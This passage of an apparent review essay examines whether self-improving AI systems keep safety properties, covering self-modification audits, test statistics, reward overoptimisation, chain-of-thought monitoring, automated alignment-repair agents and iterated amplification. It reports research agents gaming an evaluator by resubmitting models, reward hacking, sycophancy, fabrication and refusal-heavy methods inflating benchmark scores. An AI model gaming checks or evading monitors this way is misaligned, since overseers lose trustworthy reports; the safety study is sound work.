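θ<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *f*(θ<sub>*i*</sub>, τ<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the record of what the agent did and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the feedback it received. Designers choose *f* to make the sum of *u*(τ<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>) over all tasks as large as possible, and *u* usually measures performance on the tasks. If the agent loses a safety property and *u* stays the same, nothing in this process restores it. If losing the property makes *u* larger, the process favours the loss.

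### Adding safeguards and asking the models

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) added safeguards to such a loop and got more encouraging results. They tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 189 tasks split equally between coding, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 rounds of improvement on each. Scores rose by 18.3 per cent in coding, 16.8 per cent in mathematics and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. All 170 violations of the constraints they had set were in truthfulness, and 91 of them were fabrications. The constraints on code included valid syntax and a ban on certain imports, which a program can check easily. It is much harder to check automatically whether a model has made something up.

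The safeguards included a measure of drift, which combined changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the answers. Average drift was 0.354 for truthfulness, 0.320 for coding and 0.330 for mathematics, all below the alarm threshold of 0.44. So the average hardly distinguished truthfulness, where all the violations occurred, from the other two areas. *SAHOO* also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another. The rounds seem to have revised the answers to one task at a time, so the results may not carry over to lasting changes in a system.

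In the loops described so far, researchers chose what to measure, but Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, left that choice to the models. He tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro in 54 runs. Each model started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation), drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then adopted it or stopped. In a third of the runs, the task was to create a better version of itself, and the model decided what "better" meant.

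Stroganov then checked a sample of the changes from those runs. For each change, he took a question the model had used in its own testing and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new prompt. The same model, working under the old prompt, chose the better answer without knowing which was which. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers. He left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available.

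| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

One of the GPT-4o runs went through 101 versions, each with a note explaining why it was an improvement, but in 20 comparisons the judge could not reliably tell any new version from the one before. GPT-5.1's changes more often made the answers worse, mainly by making them long and less concrete. The two Claude models got most of their wins from the first prompt they wrote. Of their six later changes, two made the answers better, two made them worse and two made no difference.

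The models' own testing was weak. Over three improvement runs, GPT-4o held 531 test conversations but only once reused a question from an earlier round to see whether a gain had lasted. More than three-quarters of its conversations were routine requests, and none involved a request that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Stroganov searched 631 notes and explanations by the models and found none that considered whether a good result might be due to chance.

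Stroganov's audit shows that a model's claim to have improved itself can be very weak evidence that it did. The audit is not evidence of a loss of safety, because the judge rated the quality of answers and only the prompts changed. Values such as honesty kept appearing in the prompts, even after 100 revisions, but Stroganov measured the prompts' content, not the models' behavior.

None of the studies in these last two groups tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the models that Pu and colleagues use as examples of recent progress. Stroganov's study tested the newest models in these groups, which are from late 2025, but it did not measure safety. Newer models may keep their safety properties better, but nobody can infer that from these results.

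### Whether the losses are cheap to repair

Developers can reasonably reply that many of these losses are easy to detect and repair. Shao and colleagues detected the fall in refusals with existing test sets, which a company could run before and after every change. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model with emergent misalignment. Yong and Bach found that including a small amount of safety reasoning data in training largely prevented the loss they had observed.

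A loss caused by memory may be even easier to undo. The Qwen3-Coder agent's weights never changed, so deleting its notes would restore the version that refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests, although the company would also lose whatever the agent had learned about software.

Developers can also build the check into the process. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, which considers only new versions that still follow instructions and answer harmless requests about as well as the initial model, then selects the one with the largest gain in safety. ReSI accepted between one and three rounds of changes for each of four models, and the final tests included kinds of attack that had not appeared earlier in the process.

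But repairs can cause new problems. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which Pu and colleagues' survey also covers, a web agent built on GPT-4o received memories of past refusals. It then took fewer unsafe actions but refused more requests that it should have accepted. Some faults also remain after an apparent repair. The instruction to skip certificate checks, for example, remained after further rounds on clean tasks. Pu and colleagues note that researchers have little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the system starts changing again.

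The reply is convincing for a property such as refusal, which developers can measure and know how to train. It is much weaker for a property that nobody thought to test, and for a failure so rare that tests are unlikely to trigger it.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the company runs 3,000 independent tests on a successor and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

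(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln 20 / 3000 ≈ 0.001.

The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the successor fails in no more than about 0.1 per cent of tasks. If the successor handles a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to about 1,000 failures a day. This may be fine if a failure is a clumsy patch that the programmer rejects, but not if it is a deleted database. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level, so the company would need about 3 million clean tests to be equally confident of no more than one failure a day on average.

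The company also has to compare the successor with the system it replaces, because the standard for a safe improvement is relative. Suppose the present assistant makes one destructive edit in 10,000 and the successor would make two. The successor still has a 55 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so a company that relied on them would more likely than not approve a change that doubles the risk. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would need to run roughly 185,000 tests on each version.

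These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If the company wrote 30 basic tests and made 100 slight variations of each, the successor may well pass or fail all 100 variations of a test together. In the worst case the company has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent. Failures do cluster in practice. Sahoo and colleagues recorded 170 cases in which a later round undid an earlier gain, and 117 came from a single task.

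The calculation also assumes that the company tested only one successor. If it tests 100 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about five will pass all 3,000 tests by luck, and the company will keep those. This is a concern for systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which generate many candidates, and it is separate from the danger that the candidates learn to exploit the test.

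The company can find failures with fewer tests by using difficult cases. If these cause failures 100 times as often as normal work does, 3,000 of them would reveal about as many failures as 300,000 ordinary tests, although the company will seldom know that factor accurately. It can also release the successor to 1 per cent of its customers first. If those customers give it 10,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about ten failures on the first day. A limited release works well if staff notice the failures quickly and each one does little harm.

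### What the old tests leave out

Even millions of tests measure a system only on the kinds of task they include. Companies tend to draw tests from records of how people used the old system, so the tests resemble real work. But those records contain few tasks the old system could not do, because users soon stopped asking for them.

Let *q* be the share of the successor's work that is of a new kind. Its overall failure rate is

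(1 − *q*) *p*<sub>old</sub> + *q* *p*<sub>new</sub>,

where *p*<sub>old</sub> and *p*<sub>new</sub> are its failure rates on familiar and new kinds of task. Tests drawn from past use put a limit on *p*<sub>old</sub> but not on *p*<sub>new</sub>. Suppose the old assistant could edit single files and the successor can also move a customer's data from one database to another. If such moves make up 1 per cent of a million daily tasks and 10 per cent of them go wrong, that alone is 1,000 failures a day. The company would see none of them in its 3,000 tests.

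The old tests can also miss changes on familiar tasks. Pu and colleagues tested revisions of mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent. The tests that came with its code rejected only 25.3 per cent of the revisions that changed its behaviour. Another program, TeSearch, selected tests for their ability to detect changes, and these rejected 59.9 per cent, still missing about two in five. They also wrongly rejected 4.0 per cent of the revisions that left the agent's behaviour unchanged.

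The old system may also have passed some safety tests only because it was not capable enough to fail them. If it agreed to write malicious software but the software did not work, a test that counts only working attacks would record the result as safe. Lack of capability may explain why some of the requests that the Qwen3-Coder agent accepted did not lead to a successful attack. A more capable successor could do more harm even if it accepted the same requests.

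The company should therefore find out what the successor can do that its predecessor couldn't before deciding which safety tests to run. When the Darwin Gödel Machine went from solving 20 to 50 per cent of SWE-bench, it solved at least 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks for the first time. Past use of the first agent would offer little evidence about how its successor behaves once it can complete such tasks.

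## Correcting a fault without spoiling the measure that found it

Suppose tests show the coding-assistant company that its successor gives way whenever a programmer confidently defends insecure code. The staff can see this in the logs, and they will want to train the assistant until it stops happening. But the training may not correct the cause of the fault, or may improve the test results more than it improves the assistant.

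### Seeing a fault and being able to remove it

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, distinguishes being able to see a system's state from being able to correct it. A system is observable if its operators can work out its whole internal state from their measurements. It is controllable if they can move it from any state to any other with the inputs they have.

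Take a system of two quantities that change at each step as follows, where *u* is the operators' input:

*x*<sub>1</sub>(*t* + 1) = 1.1 *x*<sub>1</sub>(*t*)

*x*<sub>2</sub>(*t* + 1) = 0.9 *x*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

The operators measure both quantities perfectly, so the system is observable. But *u* appears only in the equation for *x*<sub>2</sub>, and *x*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on *x*<sub>1</sub>, so the operators can predict *x*<sub>1</sub> but can't change it. If *x*<sub>1</sub> starts at 1, it grows to about 2.6 after 10 steps and 117 after 50, whatever input they choose.

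A weak link between the two quantities would make the system controllable, but correcting a fault in one could briefly cause a much larger fault in the other. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> also received 0.1 *x*<sub>2</sub> at each step. Starting from *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, the operators could bring both to zero in two steps with inputs of −12.1 and 10.89. After the first step, *x*<sub>2</sub> would be −12.1, about twelve times the size of the original fault.

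The analogy with AI is limited. A language model's developers can change all of its weights, so no part of it is out of reach in the way that *x*<sub>1</sub> is. But they have no equations for working out which changes would remove the fault and leave everything else alone, and they measure the model's behaviour imperfectly. They can also switch the model off or go back to an older version, while the example has no input like that. The example still shows that seeing a fault clearly is no evidence that the available corrections will act on it.

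### Finding where a behaviour is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the plausible expectation that developers who know where in a model a behaviour comes from will also know what to change. The test used 652 facts that could be correctly recalled by GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is now long out of date.

The researchers located each fact with a method called Causal Tracing. They garbled the subject of a prompt, such as the Space Needle in a prompt about which city it is in, until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original internal values at a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the right answer recovered. A strong recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. Next, they used an editing method called ROME to replace the fact with a false one at various layers.

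The place where tracing found a fact was a poor guide to where edits would work best. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8 per cent. In a version of the task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing results and edit success were related, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

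The edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99 per cent of the largest possible change, even though tracing often placed the fact elsewhere. So developers can sometimes correct a model without knowing where the behaviour is stored. The same result weakens the inference that a successful edit shows the editors found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines that inference.

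Later work on other behaviours has found more use for this kind of knowledge. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activations mediates refusal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that combined edits to this direction with further safety training to make a model harder to trick into harmful answers. To reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, the agents often pushed a model's activations away from a sycophantic direction and used the resulting answers as training examples. Whether sycophancy is "stored" in that direction hardly matters for this purpose, as long as the answers improve.

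### What selection does to a score

The company needs a score to tell whether the correction worked, whatever method it uses. The score is a proxy for what the company wants, and it can improve without the company getting that.

Suppose the staff train 100 versions of the assistant and keep the one with the highest score. Each score is *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is true quality and *E* is measurement error. *Q* and *E* are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of 100 standard normal values is about 2.5 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages about 2.5 × √2 ≈ 3.5.

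To find what the winner is really worth, the staff can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for this situation. With averages of zero, it reduces to

E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)).

Because the variances are equal, the expected quality is half the score, or about 1.8, and the other half is luck. With a perfect measure, the company would have picked a version with a quality of 2.5.

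Selection still helped, because an average version has a quality of 0. Choosing from 10,000 versions would raise the winning score to about 5.4 and the winner's quality to about 2.7. In this model, choosing from more versions always gives a better assistant, but its score exceeds its quality by a growing amount. That is a problem if the company will release only a version with a quality of at least 3, because a winner with a score of 3.5 seems to qualify but usually does not.

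A second test with its own error would give the winner about 1.8 on average, which would expose the difference. This is the reason to have a held-out check, a test or monitor whose results developers don't use for training or selection. If the staff used the second test to choose among the ten best versions, luck would start to inflate that score too.

### Errors with a heavy tail

Normally distributed errors are seldom very large. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* of at least 1. The largest error is then typically around 10 among 100 versions and around 100 among 10,000, while the highest quality among 10,000 is only about 4. The version with the largest error therefore almost always wins. Because error and quality are independent, that version is on average about as good as one picked at random, so the search has gained the company almost nothing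 despite the very high winning score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, and the two are independent, then as the required score rises without limit, the average quality of the versions that reach it returns to the average for all versions. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the versions that reach the required score instead rises without limit.

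Developers often try to limit such damage by penalising a model for moving too far from the original. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both models give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty may not help when the error is heavy-tailed.

This is because a model can raise its average score by producing extreme outputs very rarely. In the example above, errors over 1,000 have a one-in-a-million chance. A model that produced them 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by more than 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. With errors over 100,000, it could get a gain that large by producing them once in 10,000 outputs, at a divergence of about 0.001. The model and its average quality would be almost unchanged.

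The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests and ambiguous in one. When they searched for inputs with extreme scores, using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only 0.026. This is fairly reassuring about those two models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. But future sources of reward may be different, and the reassuring theorems assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. In code review, for example, a confident explanation might raise a patch's score most when the patch is wrong.

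They suggest using a light-tailed or bounded reward to prevent the catastrophic case. But a limit on the score does not prevent cheating. Eurisko's scores had a maximum, and its rule H59 got close to it by cheating.

### How far developers can optimise against a learned score

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers optimise a language model too hard against a proxy. Normally, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers optimise the language model to score well on the reward model. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those.

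As optimisation went on, true quality rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

best of *n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the gain in true quality, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In best-of-*n*, a developer samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. For best-of-*n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and *d* is its square root, so choosing from 100 answers gives *d* ≈ 1.9. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and confirmed it at 60,000.

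If the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, more selection would always help, so such errors cannot explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that some other effect is involved. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

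These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are long obsolete, but later researchers have found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in *d* fit about as well, so the formula's exact form may not mean much.

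Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the permitted KL divergence and σ the standard deviation of true quality, the expected gain is at most

σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. They derive it by treating the problem as choosing among normally distributed values. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, and nobody can use the comparisons to do better than pick the best of those. The best of *m* normal values is roughly √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above average, which gives the logarithm. The divergence limits the gain separately, because it restricts how strongly the model can favour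 the answers it has found to be good.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. When the comparisons contained no errors, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain achieved, but for the smallest proxy a curve based on log *M* fitted almost as well. They did not test human preferences or retrain the language model whose answers they selected.

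If they are right, a company can't easily collect enough judgments to make hard optimisation safe. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raised √(log *M*) by only 40 per cent. They advise letting the budget *K* grow in step with log(*pM*). A smaller budget doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimising against the proxy.

### Training on a signal or holding it out

When a monitor finds a fault in an AI system, developers can train the system on the monitor's output or keep the monitor only as a check. Training against the monitor can make it less informative. But if developers never train on its output, they may know about a harmful fault and lack the best signal for removing it.

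Developers face this choice with the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this text may contain things that training rewards a model for leaving out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can read it and flag a suspicious action for review or block it. OpenAI says it does not show the chain of thought to its automated graders, the models that score outputs during training. The company gives up a possible training signal to keep the chain of thought as a source of evidence.

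Developers have not always followed this practice. OpenAI reported that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged the monitoring, and mostly agreed with its analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. That is reassuring about those models, but the accident shows that developers have to check whether a signal they believe they kept out of training was actually kept out.

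Training can still shape the chain of thought when graders don't see it, because reasoning that leads to rewarded answers tends to become more common. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* therefore measures how well a monitor can predict features of a model's behaviour, such as deception. It finds that reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models does not appear to make monitoring meaningfully harder, and that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer. OpenAI has also released many of the tests and added results for models from o3 to GPT-5.4, so that others can see whether monitoring gets worse from one model to the next.

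A company could instead use a monitor only to accept or reject finished versions. Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of faulty versions and never rejects a good one. If half of the company's versions are faulty, about 9 per cent of those it accepts will be faulty. If 90 per cent are faulty, about 47 per cent of those accepted will be. This method therefore works well only if training usually produces good versions. The monitor is also no longer a fully held-out check, since it decides which versions survive. If the staff keep adjusting the training until a version passes, the monitor gradually becomes a training target.

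### Automated researchers that repaired known faults

Chen and colleagues' study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is good evidence that developers can successfully optimise against their safety tests when they know the faults well and measure them in several ways.

In the study, research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, one at a time. The faults included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on one open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate evaluator.

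The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new model had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not make up for one failure with a large gain elsewhere. The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions. They were also not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and another AI system checked their code against these rules.

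The researchers withheld two more measures from the agents. One was an extra benchmark for each fault, which the agents did not know about. The other was Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system invents conversations designed to provoke the fault. The researchers treat Petri as the final test because they used the extra benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, but did not use Petri to select anything.

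Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents partly repaired every fault, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The highest-scoring method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the extra benchmark. Under Petri, the selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results go further than those of the earlier agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

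Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. One team worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. The team closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 per cent on two related ones. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress, on average, on the others. On two of those three benchmarks, methods the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests scored much higher than the ones they accepted, because a model that refuses nearly everything does very well on a test of refusal.

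Even with several benchmarks, the score was a better guide at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. In Petri's deception ratings, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. Quality levelled off but did not clearly fall, whereas it did fall in the study by Gao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two faults, and they say that slow but steady gains could produce the same pattern.

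### What the agents could change

Another experiment in the study closely resembles the control-theory example. The researchers repeated the work on sycophancy with the same model and benchmarks but restricted what the agents could change. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. Self-distillation trains it to keep its outputs close to those of a frozen copy of itself.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
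|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

All four groups of agents could measure the fault equally well. The group limited to fine-tuning on any permitted data tried more methods than the others and still did worst, so its problem was how it was allowed to correct the fault. The differences come from one run under each condition, and the one between 4.5 and 6.0 per cent may well be due to chance. Even the unrestricted agents left almost three-quarters of the sycophancy gap open.

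### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 in all. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to the participants.

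The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The agents could see each result and try again, while the humans submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

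Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, but they see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Thirty runs that started the agents from a human idea performed about as well as 30 that did not.

### The limits of the study

After the repairs, scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic says the repairs did not degrade capabilities. The capability check was too coarse to catch these losses, since it would usually detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. This may also matter for safety, because a model that follows instructions less reliably is harder for an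 overseer to direct.

A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, which is the simplest form of the best-of-100 problem. None of the methods the study reports came from these 39 attempts. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

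The experiment closest to real succession is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Within about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer a held-out check, and the 65 per cent may partly reflect selection.

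The paper's title, which limits the claim to well-characterised failures, fits the evidence better than the broader title on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents could not work on faults too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and the results may not carry over to alignment research with no clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Any later improvement might involve such training, and the company would then have to test for the old faults again, because even harmless training can weaken a model's safety.

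## Checking that the overseer can still judge the successor

Tests and repairs help only if someone can tell good work from bad. Suppose the next version of the company's assistant rewrites whole systems in patches of 50,000 lines. The staff can still log the patches, test them and switch the assistant off. But any reviewer would need more than a week to read one patch carefully, and the assistant submits several a day.

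In a case like this, the inductive version of the inference holds only if the overseer improves along with the system. The usual proposal is to have AI help the overseer judge the successor.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, does this in a loop. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a person *H* and an AI system *X* that answers questions. One round goes like this:

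1. The person receives a hard question, splits it into smaller ones and gives these to copies of *X*.
2. The person reads the copies' answers and combines them into an answer to the original question.
3. Developers train *X* to give that answer directly, without the person or the splitting.
4. The person starts again with the improved copies and can now answer slightly harder questions.

At first *X* answers at random, so the person ignores it and *X* learns from the person's unaided answers to easy questions. After that, the person with copies of *X* is always a little better than *X* alone, and training keeps bringing *X* closer to that level.

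For the 50,000-line patch, a reviewer might ask one copy of the present assistant which parts touch customers' data, ask another whether anything changes who has access, and follow up on odd answers before reaching a verdict. The next assistant learns to give the same verdict directly, and the reviewer then uses copies of it to review larger patches. If she asks ten questions each time and every round works perfectly, after six rounds the assistant answers as well as a team of 111,111 reviewers arranged in a hierarchy.

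*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that also includes inspection. Whenever the model changes, the person, aided by the model, both examines it and supplies answers for it to imitate.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a search uses the network many times to find better ones, and developers train the network to predict what the search will choose. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that a game of Go has a winner, so developers can use the rules to tell whether the program is improving. In iterated amplification, the only standard is the person's judgement of how to split questions and combine answers.

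Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Training with the loop was almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program that always split the problems correctly took the person's place, so the experiment shows that the loop can be stable when the splitting is right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

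### What has to hold at the start and at each step

The person's first judgements have to be sound, and the first system has to be safe to consult. If that system defers to confident programmers, as the company's assistant did, it will mislead the reviewer it is supposed to help.

In every later round, the help has to make the person's judgement better. The combined answer has to be as trustworthy as the small answers that went into it. The successor then has to match the combined answers, even on questions nobody asked in training, without also learning anything harmful.

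Christiano makes the first of these conditions more precise in *Capability amplification* (2019). A policy is a way of behaving, and the amplified version of policy *A*, written *A*⁺, is the best that people can do in a fixed time with copies of *A*. Policy *C* is reachable from *A* if a chain of policies leads from *A* to *C* and each is no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction is a division of all policies into a lower and an upper group such that nobody can amplify a policy in the lower group to match any in the upper group. Extra rounds of the loop cannot get past an obstruction.

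Christiano gives the example of a team that has to write a good textbook on general relativity, where each member works for one day and has never come across calculus. A day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across the team. He says this sounds like a hard problem. Code review could run into the same difficulty if a patch is dangerous only because of how forty harmless-looking parts interact.

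### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In 2018 MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, published his objections to the scheme with Christiano's replies. One objection is that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Yudkowsky adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which somebody who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Even if the whole room understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order food they like. Similarly, a reviewer's good intentions can affect only what the reviewer understands. If thousands of copies each handle a fragment and none sees the whole, their good intentions may have no effect on the result.

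Christiano replies that misalignment comes from some process in the system optimising for the wrong thing. He would start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. He accepts that aligned agents can together carry out an unaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. The two men disagree about how far simple agents can break up hard thinking into pieces they can follow. Christiano wanted to settle that by experiment.

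Yudkowsky also worries about inexact imitation. He likes the scheme because an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the person, but training produces approximate copies. A copy that behaves like a slightly less clever version of a careful reviewer would be fairly safe, but one that people merely can't tell from the reviewer could differ in any way that people can't detect. He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Checking that the program solves the cube is easy, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder.

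Sampling is a slow way to find rare differences. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an imitator produces a billion messages, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted, so about 1,000 bad messages would get through. To move the odds against that imitator to 1,000 to 1, testers would need about 7 million comparisons with a real person, each taking the person a day. Christiano thinks better mathematics could, under plausible assumptions, cut this to a small fixed number of comparisons for each bad imitator.

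But he agrees that nobody can count on perfect imitation. He relies instead on a smarter overseer that can look inside the weaker system for harmful side effects, and on methods for finding the situations in which a system would behave worst. He hopes that amplification will supply the smarter overseer. He writes that if either approach turned out to be impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He also hopes to ensure that an imperfect copy is less competent than the original but no less aligned.

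The remaining objection is to starting the loop with a system that imitates people. Yudkowsky thinks it is harder to imitate someone than to outperform them. For example, a Go program that beat the 19th-century master Shusaku would be easier to build than one whose games scholars could not tell from his. A system that could imitate people faithfully would therefore be powerful and dangerous before the loop began. If developers already had a way to trust such a system, they could use it directly and would not need the loop.

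This last objection is weaker than it used to be, but it still partly holds. Language models learn largely from human text, and companies already use them to review code, so developers have a capable model to start from. They still have to show that this model is aligned enough to be the first judge in a long series.

### Whether errors build up or die away

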